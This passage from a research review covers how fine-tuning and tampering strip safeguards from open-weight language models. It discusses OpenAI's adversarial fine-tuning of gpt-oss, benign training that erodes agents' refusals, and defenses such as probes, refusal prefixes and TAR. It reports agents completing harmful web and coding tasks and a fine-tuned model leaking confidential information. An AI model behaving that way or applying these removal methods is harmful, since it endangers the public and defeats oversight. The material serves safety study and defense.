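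The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the original model and three of the unlearned models. Guessing would give about 25%. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of each model's longer answers on ordinary topics.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
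| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Someone who tested the representation-rerouting model with prompts alone would conclude that the knowledge was gone, but tampering restored nearly all of it. The model with tamper attack resistance withstood tampering much better, but it could barely write fluently, so its resistance was of little use. Every method that kept the model useful lost more than 30 percentage points of its protection within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

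On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two fine-tuning attacks that didn't use harmless text recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to their co-authors there. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. The success of milder tampering tended to rise and fall with that of the prompt attacks, so adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

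They repeated the comparison on nine versions of Llama that various teams had fine-tuned, eight to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting. With only nine models, they found no clear evidence that success at tampering reliably correlated with success with their standard prompt attacks.

The figure of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it looks because the models are not independent. Most are snapshots from the same eight methods, and all descend from one model with 8 billion weights. More importantly for open-weight models, the untried attacks were all prompts. The study therefore supports the idea that a little fine-tuning usually reveals at least as much as clever prompting, but not that it reveals as much as a lot of fine-tuning. In the invented example, a tester who stopped at the $200 version would still not know about the $3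 million one. To find out, a developer has to spend roughly as much as a serious attacker would, which OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

### The gpt-oss study: attacker and budget

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues studied a nearly final version of the larger one. They assessed it against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

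According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know not only how the released model behaved but also whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. This is a question about worst-case risk. OpenAI also asked about marginal risk, meaning whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

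Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, a strong system for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. They assumed this attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate the attacker, they used the internal reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

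The attacker's assumed seven-figure budget is generous. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding the experiments that led up to the training run. The assumed attacker therefore mainly lacks the expertise and data to build such a model, rather than the computing power.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed about the same. The modified version therefore stayed within the formula's limit on lost usefulness. The team then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of them.

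### Biology: design and results

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to browse the web and gave it specialised biology material. They expected browsing to matter because it had substantially raised the biology scores of earlier OpenAI models.

The team used four main tests and compared the results with those of human experts, OpenAI's proprietary model o3, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 not to refuse, so its results served as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 through clever prompting. The team used prompts to get around the open-weight models' refusals but did not fine-tune those models.

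| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
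| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The first test shows how much an evaluation of only the released model can miss. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. The other tests mostly use harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. The released model rarely refused these, so gains had to come mainly from better skills or from browsing. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had added training to address this weakness.

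The baselines are calculated in different ways. On the tacit-knowledge test, 80% is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. Every model tested beat 63%, the cutoff for the top fifth of individual experts. TroubleshootingBench also uses a top-fifth cutoff, based on twelve experts with doctorates. A model can score below these baselines and still do better than many individual experts.

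The team also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most popular answer, which didn't improve the scores.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, took part in a separate evaluation with four more tests, covering knowledge of pathogens, methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and expertise that few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In a wider assessment that included agent tasks and manual testing, SecureBio rated the fine-tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI compared them in its own follow-up and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

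### Cybersecurity: design and results

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model as an agent in a sandbox with a terminal, standard security tools and a web browser. The model practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The team blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

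Training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed three percentage points below o3's. The team also tried five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack. Without help, every model, including o3, scored 0%. OpenAI's study and its model card disagree about the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", while the model card says that no model solved any scenario even with hints. The study tested a nearly final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the released one, so their scores are not exactly comparable, but neither document explains the discrepancy.

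Wallace and colleagues looked into why the training had helped so little. Removing refusals couldn't raise the cyber scores, because the original model never refused these tasks. Browsing didn't help much either, because the agent didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures happened because the agent wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

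The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts, and a harness that generated several possible next steps and had the model choose one. Neither added more than four percentage points.

A persistent attacker could simply retry. To estimate the effect, the team fitted this formula to the results:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

In this formula, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much repeated attempts resemble each other. Attempts are independent when α is 1, and later attempts tend to repeat the mistakes of earlier ones when α is lower. In an invented example with p = 10% and 12 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 72% if α = 1 and 31% if α = 0.5.

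The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional challenges. They note that this might be practical for a well-funded attacker working on a private machine to find vulnerabilities in public code. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would risk attracting attention.

### OpenAI's conclusion and the outside review

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but did not substantially advance what open models could do. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

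Three outside reviewers commented on the method before release: the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. The changes included more training on debugging protocols and a new test, TroubleshootingBench, whose material was not available online.

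METR (2025) conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review, and OpenAI asked it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

METR judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six urgent recommendations it received from METR and only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose them.

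### How well the inference holds

OpenAI mainly argues that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no more capable than o3, and that o3 was below High. Outsiders can examine the first claim in the published comparisons, but they have to take the second largely on trust because the thresholds are secret. The judgment that o3 was below High was also fairly close in biology. According to METR, o3 had passed the expert baselines in three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. It later fell short on TroubleshootingBench too. The conclusion about biology therefore depends heavily on whether debugging laboratory protocols is a real obstacle for novices, as OpenAI assumes.

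The argument has more room for error in cybersecurity, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below High and none of the models could complete a cyber range unaided.

The scores are still lower bounds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their harnesses simple, and that an attacker could do more pre-training, for example to restore material that OpenAI had filtered out. The harness may matter most, because many of the cyber failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use, which a better harness might reduce. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can run it in a harness from late 2026.

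The assumed budget also goes out of date. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post about safeguards for open-weight models, argues that the need for engineering expertise is a fragile barrier because capable AI agents can increasingly provide it. An attacker who would have needed a specialist team in 2025 may later need only a good agent and the money to run it. A developer's worst-case test should therefore allow for more skill than today's typical attacker has.

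#### The rivals were not fine-tuned

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the competing open-weight models, most of which also lacked browsing. They acknowledge that this understates the worst case for the competing models. The error makes gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it does, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the release added little. The argument is strong where an unmodified competing model already matched the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

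TroubleshootingBench is the exception, because both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open-weight models. Fine-tuning the other models might have closed the gap, but nobody tested this. The gap is in the skill that was keeping these models below the experts, and averaging scores across the four tests could hide it.

An attacker can also combine models. One reviewer suggested measuring how much an open model adds when the attacker tries a stronger proprietary model first and uses the open model only for requests the proprietary one refuses. OpenAI declined because proprietary models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the test would have revealed little. That is a reasonable objection to using those questions, but it leaves open how much an unrestricted open model helps with dangerous requests, which proprietary models are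 more likely to refuse.

#### Self-improvement was left out

The team did no extra training to raise the model's ability to speed up AI research. They said that gpt-oss was not close to High in this area, and that a little more training was unlikely to help much because its original training had already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI did test the released model, which scored two percentage points below the proprietary o4-mini at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff.

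The cyber results give this reasoning some indirect support, since extra training didn't fix the agent's general weaknesses there either. But this evidence comes from a different domain, and it would be much less convincing for a stronger agent already near the threshold.

#### The comparisons date from mid-2025

The marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on which open models are already available. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which was weaker on several biology tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking appeared while OpenAI was still testing, so releasing gpt-oss a few weeks earlier would have added more risk.

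By late 2026, much stronger open-weight models are available, so gpt-oss probably adds very little beyond them. The finding that fine-tuned open-weight models are far from dangerous in cybersecurity can't be applied to these newer models, so each one needs its own worst-case test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In mid-2025, by contrast, gpt-oss often failed at cybersecurity exercises because it couldn't manage its time.

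### Which developers report tampering tests

Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't mention tampering tests. In their survey, published in March 2026, they knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering either, according to Che and colleagues.

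It is unclear whether any developer has followed OpenAI's example since that survey. The published safety information for two of the leading 2026 releases, both from Z.ai, doesn't describe this kind of testing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one of them, GLM-5.2, and found its safeguards mixed. The model would help an agent develop software exploits and answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, but it appeared harder to manipulate with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI notes that it measured resistance to prompts, and that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless of its test results.

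Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons and gave selected partners access first. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai added three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights, and Wallace and colleagues removed that kind of protection from gpt-oss almost completely. These measures may well reduce misuse through Z.ai's own service, but they don't measure how dangerous a fine-tuned GLM-5.3 would be.

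Cost is one likely reason for the lack of tests. Few developers can spend millions of dollars attacking their own model, and smaller efforts give weaker lower bounds. Developers also face little outside pressure. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that they measure safety privately, by their own standards, and are not obliged to publish the results.

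Outsiders can do some of this work after release, but too late to affect the decision to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues have published their toolkit for measuring the safety gap, and *TamperBench* offers a common set of attacks and scores. But Casper and colleagues caution that no framework yet covers all the ways to tamper with a model, and that results can depend heavily on the exact training settings.

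## Experiments on harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals on purpose, but a developer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while training it for ordinary work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small number of openly harmful examples could undo a model's safety training, and that harmless examples also eroded it, though less. They suggested that the model might forget what it had learned about harmful requests, or that training it to be helpful might work against its training to be harmless.

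Developers often fine-tune models on agent tasks to make them better at using tools. An agent can do damage directly, whereas a harmful answer in a chat does damage only if someone acts on it.

### Agents trained on web and coding tasks

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested whether harmless training also makes agents less safe. They fine-tuned three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights on demonstrations of ordinary web navigation and, separately, ordinary coding. They fine-tuned the proprietary models GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on only the coding data.

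The team gave each model harmless and harmful tasks before and after training. For the harmful web tasks, they built seven mock websites, including a shop, a forum and a mail service, and gave the agents tasks such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse. A program checked the state of the page to see whether the agent had finished. The harmful coding tasks, such as deleting critical system files, ran in a sandbox.

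| Model and field | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, coding | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
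| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, coding | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.0% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, coding | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

After training, every model completed more harmful tasks, but GLM and Qwen also refused slightly more often on the web tasks.

### Willingness and skill

An agent can complete more harmful tasks after fine-tuning because it refuses less or because it has become more capable. The results on 63 harmful web tasks show both effects. Assuming no run counted as both a refusal and a completion, the original Llama completed 15 tasks, refused 20 and failed at the other 28 without refusing. After training, it completed 39, refused 5 and failed at 19. Qwen went from 9 completed, 2 refused and 52 failed to 36 completed, 8 refused and 19 failed. Qwen had almost never refused before training,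 and it became more dangerous because it learned to operate the websites.

Greater skill doesn't fully explain the change. After fine-tuning, Llama's score on harmless coding tasks stayed the same, but it completed 23 percentage points more of the harmful ones and refused 13 points fewer. The harmless tasks were simulated household chores carried out through code, so Llama may have gained some skill that this test didn't measure.

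The refusal rates also depend on the prompt. The web agents were told to try their best not to reject the user's demand. They got this instruction both before and after training, so the comparison is fair, but they might refuse more often under a neutral prompt.

With 63 tasks, the web percentages are imprecise. For a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Llama this gives 23.8% ± 10.5 points before training and 61.9% ± 12.0 points after. The margin on the difference is √(10.5² + 12.0²), or about 16 points, so the increase is real and probably lies between 22 and 54 points. Refusals rose by one task for GLM and six for Qwen, and both rises could be due to chance. So could Qwen's gain on harmless web tasks, from 5 to 12 out of 165.

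The coding results are based on 2,085 harmful tasks, which reduces the margin of error to about two points. Many of those tasks are variants of one another within 24 categories, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than that. None of these margins accounts for variation between training runs, and Hahm and colleagues report only one result per model and field.

### A prefix that restores refusals

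All of the original Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". After fine-tuning, the model instead gave high probability to words that start an action. A language model continues from whatever text is already there, so Hahm and colleagues tried putting "I can't" at the start of every response. The fine-tuned agent then refused all the harmful web tasks. But its success on harmless tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3% on the web and from 84.3% to 46.8% in coding. (The paper gives a lower figure, 71.8%, for the same coding agent in its main results. It also gives two figures for the harmful web tasks that the agent completed without a prefix, 61.9% and 76.2%. It explains neither difference.)

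They then searched for a less blunt prefix. In each round, a second language model proposed several opening sentences, and the team tried each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks. A sentence's score was the share of harmless tasks the agent didn't refuse plus the share of harmful tasks it refused. The best sentences served as examples for the next round. The best sentence for Llama on web tasks was a statement that the agent helps with constructive tasks and refuses harmful ones.

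With this sentence in place, Llama refused 79.4% of the harmful web tasks and completed 9.5%. On average across models, refusals rose by 68 points on web tasks and 45 points on coding tasks, while success on harmless tasks fell by about two points. The largest drop was about five points.

The prefix works less well in coding, where Llama still refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks and Qwen 29.9%. It also requires control over the start of the model's response, which the team didn't have with the two proprietary models, so they added the sentence to the end of the user's prompt instead. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini then refused about 70% of harmful coding tasks, but Llama refused only 14.3% of harmful web tasks with the same workaround. The prefix can help developers who want a safe agent, but anyone who runs the harness can delete it.

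### Which training weakens refusals most

Hahm and colleagues trained on only two kinds of data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, though with chat models rather than agents. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, sent each version 288 harmful requests, and had two language models judge the answers. They counted a version's refusals as weakened if harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

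| Training method and data | Versions | Refusals clearly weakened |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, instruction data | 72 | 63 |
| LoRA, task data | 48 | 3 |
| Full fine-tuning, instruction data | 18 | 18 |

The instruction data were varied requests with helpful answers, including one set about coding. The task data were maths word problems and medical exam questions. The three exceptions in the task row are all versions of one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose from 1% to between 24% and 36% after training on maths. Agent data probably affects refusals more as instruction data does, because each example shows the model carrying out a request.

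Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Averaged over the nine versions trained on instruction data with each method, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 44% of harmful requests after LoRA and 76% after full fine-tuning, compared with 0.7% as released. For Qwen3-8B the averages were 27% and 52%, up from 3.1%. Cao and colleagues used one fixed recipe for each method and didn't adjust the recipes to produce equally skilled models, so part of the gap may come from how much each recipe changed the model. They also didn't try full fine-tuning on task data.

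The results also depended on chance. Cao and colleagues trained every combination of model, data and method three times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Harmful compliance typically differed by 5 percentage points between the three runs, and by as much as 26. Qwen3-14B complied with 1.4% of harmful requests as released, and with 10%, 13% and 36% after three separate runs on the same coding instructions. A team that trained the model only once could have found either a modest effect or a serious one.

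### What the frozen probes show

A model may answer a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. These two problems would need different repairs, but a refusal rate can't separate them. Cao and colleagues did so with probes, the same kind of tool that Alisch and colleagues used to score agents' emotions.

At a given layer, the internal state is a list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns it into a score:

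score = w · h + b

The team chose w and b so that, in the original model, 432 harmful requests got high scores and 432 harmless ones got low scores. They then froze the probe and applied it to the fine-tuned versions, using new requests. This tested whether the information that separates harmful from harmless requests was still in the model in the same form. A good result from a new probe fitted to each version would only have shown that the information was still somewhere in the model.

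To measure how well a probe separates the two groups, they used

d′ = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of the scores

and divided the d′ of the fine-tuned version by the d′ of the original. A result of 1 means that the probe works as well as before.

The result depended on where the probe read the model's state. A chat model receives the user's request followed by a few fixed markers that signal the start of the model's turn. At the last token of the request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, even in one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last marker, just before the answer begins, the median ratio was 0.87 in versions that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those that had not. The scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which had not changed. Versions whose harmful compliance had risen more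 had lower ratios (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single version, the scores of the harmful requests it complied with had moved furthest.

The simplest reading is that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. This reading counts against forgetting, one of the two causes that Qi and colleagues proposed. It also fits the success of Hahm and colleagues' prefix, which acts at the start of the answer and adds no knowledge about harm.

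"Recognise" is a slightly stronger word than the experiment supports. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the compliance. Some of the near-perfect separation also comes from the test material, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may differ in style. The probes were weaker on requests from other collections, even in the original models. In versions with weakened refusals, the median ratio at the end of the request fell to 0.84 on these requests, still well above the 0.46 just before the answer.

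Hahm and colleagues pushed the fine-tuned Llama's internal state in the direction that their probe associated with harmful requests. The agent then refused 96% of harmful web tasks and 98% of harmless ones. The push evidently controls refusal, but it didn't restore the agent's ability to refuse selectively.

### Protecting refusals during training

Other remedies change the training itself. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, compares the weight changes made by a LoRA adapter with those the developer made when turning the model into a safe assistant. Where the two don't match well enough, it keeps only the part of the adapter's change that fits. This requires the weights from before and after the developer's training, and the developer may not have published both. *RefusalGuard*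 (2026) presents a method that preserves the internal structure behind refusals during fine-tuning, and reports that the method kept models much safer than ordinary LoRA did, with competitive maths scores.

*RefusalGuard* also reports that ordinary LoRA training on a set of maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems, and it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests in all three runs, slightly less than before training. The two studies used different tests and training set-ups, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A statement such as "maths data is safe" therefore holds only for a particular model, amount of training and test.

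Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that safety results can depend heavily on the amount of training and the test used. They trained four small models for five passes through various harmless datasets and tested them after each pass. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the end, the two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as at the start. Cao and colleagues gave all their versions the same short training, so some might have recovered with longer training.

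The judge can also be wrong. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered many safety questions with a single character. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so the test counted a lost ability to answer as a loss of safety. This error is less likely to have affected the results of Cao and colleagues, whose judges had a separate label for incoherent text, or those of Hahm and colleagues, whose web test counted harm only when the agent finished the task.

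Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by how well the model learns its task, and comparing remedies on that basis. Otherwise a remedy can look safe only because the model has learned less.

### Reinforcement learning

All the experiments so far used supervised fine-tuning. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that reinforcement learning is safer when a program can check the answers, as in maths and coding. They back this with a theoretical bound. For a given prompt, let s be the chance that a particular way of answering is safe and g the chance that it succeeds. Let β be the strength with which training holds the model close to its original behaviour. Then

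change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and E is the average. Both are taken over the original model's ways of answering. If safe and unsafe answers succeed equally often, the covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25. The average slightly overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning because it includes models that had never had safety training and had plenty of room to improve. On the largest test, with 1,000 requests, reinforcement learning raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 15.7% in the 32-billion-parameter model that had already been trained as an assistant. Two supervised models built from the same original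 reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Reinforcement learning clearly did less damage here, though the supervised models were trained on different data, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

This reassurance may not extend to agents. A harmful answer to a maths problem earns no extra reward, but an agent rewarded for completing requests gains nothing by refusing. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 to 32 billion weights to answer harmless questions using a search engine. The trained agents did as well as the original models on an ordinary refusal test. When asked about money laundering, for example, an agent would typically decline and search for the legal consequences instead.

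The difference, which a standard refusal test would have missed, appeared when a short added instruction made the model search before it could refuse. The original models still tended to search for something harmless. The trained agents ran a series of harmful searches, and their search safety scores were up to about 70 points lower on a 100-point scale. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is higher for searches that closely match the question.

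Their fix subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the internal state behind a search points in the direction associated with harmful searches. It restored the original level of safety with little loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computation. The team tested it only against the kind of trigger that had revealed the problem, so an attacker who knows about the penalty might still get around it.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents. Agents trained first to be safe and then to be helpful kept 84% of their safety gains. In this study, safety mostly meant taking care with legitimate but risky or vague requests, such as an instruction that leaves out an important detail. An agent could therefore keep that habit and still lose some of its refusals.

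### Larger models

Few of these experiments used large models. In Cao and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 family, average harmful compliance after LoRA training on instruction data was 27% for the model with 8 billion weights, 19% with 14 billion and 17% with 32 billion. All three had started at about 3% or less. Larger models may be somewhat more robust, but the team used the same adapter rank throughout, so the difference may also arise because the adapter was a smaller part of the larger models. The strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are far larger than any of these.

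In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 1,000 synthetic records of harmless tool use. In a staged scenario, the model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs before fine-tuning and 15.5% after. The rate was 11.0% after fine-tuning on records written by a different model, and 7.3% after fine-tuning on a public dataset of tool use.

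Dixit also had a model write records that contained harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process, and then deleted those actions from the records. Training on the cleaned records raised leaking to 24.6%, almost the same as the 24.9% with the harmful actions left in. Such a dataset may therefore be unsafe to train on even if a developer inspects it and finds nothing harmful.

These percentages come from 1,000 runs of a single prompt, so they are precise for that scenario but provide little evidence about others. In a blackmail scenario, the model trained on harmless records did no worse than the original. No one asked the model to leak anything, so the experiment measures something closer to the broad misalignment that sometimes follows narrow training than to compliance with a harmful request.

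### Testing the fine-tuned agent in its harness

A developer's published safety score doesn't apply to an agent that someone else has fine-tuned. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B as released complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning, compliance ranged from 0.3% to 84.4%, depending on the data, the method and the seed.

The harness can change the result even when the weights stay the same. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models in five harnesses built for scientific research, using 50 harmful chemistry requests. A request counted as successful if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests on its own, and to 2%, 4%, 20%, 24% and 72% in the five harnesses.

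A newer model, GPT-6-Luna, did no worse in any harness when the requests were direct. But when an automated attacker kept rewording them in response to the model's answers, the attacker's success rate rose from 2% for the model alone to between 8% and 30% in the harnesses. With only 50 requests, differences of a few percentage points mean little. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of a harness are responsible. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) looks for the cause by measuring how different parts of an agent's context affect the internal signals linked to refusal.

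A team can find out where a loss of safety comes from by testing the original and the fine-tuned model, each with and without the harness. The numbers in this example are invented and are the share of harmful requests that succeed.

| | Plain chat | In the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned model | 10% | 45% |

The harness alone adds 10 points and fine-tuning alone adds 8. If the two effects only added up, the finished agent would be at 20%. The other 25 points come from combining them, and a team that tested only the fine-tuned model in chat, or only the original model in the harness, would miss them. Cao and colleagues didn't use agent harnesses and Lee and colleagues didn't fine-tune anything, so neither study shows how large this combined effect usually is.

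The test also needs enough tasks. With 63 per version, as in Hahm and colleagues' web test, the margin of error on a change is about 16 points. Reducing it to 5 points when success rates are near 50% takes about 770 tasks per version. Teams that want to draw conclusions about a dataset or method, and not just one finished agent, should also train with several seeds. All teams should record refusals, failures and completed tasks separately. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the safety test whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic that connects them changes.

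## Stress tests of safeguards meant to survive tampering

OpenAI trained away nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals, and developers who fine-tune a model for ordinary work often weaken its refusals by accident. Researchers have therefore looked for model-level safeguards that better withstand retraining. Some train a finished model against simulated attacks so that real attacks have less effect. Others filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model lacks the knowledge.

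Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, both approaches can only lower the worst-case score W(M) for an attacker with a limited budget.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR). The method first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training, and then strengthens that safeguard with two nested loops.

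The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the current model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of examples. The outer loop plays the defender. It measures how harmful the attacked copy has become and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would do less damage. The algorithm then discards the copy and starts again with another simulated attack. Overall, it looks for weights θ that minimise

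λ₁ × (average of L_harm(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_harm is low when the attacked copy is still safe, and L_useful is low when the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would carry through all 64 steps would take a lot of computation. As an approximation, TAR calculates which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original.

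To protect refusals, L_harm rewards the attacked copy for still being more likely to refuse than comply. To keep dangerous knowledge out of reach, it rewards the copy for spreading its next-token probabilities as evenly as possible on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues had also tried rewarding a large prediction error, but the attacker's error then jumped only in the first few steps and came back down as the attack continued.

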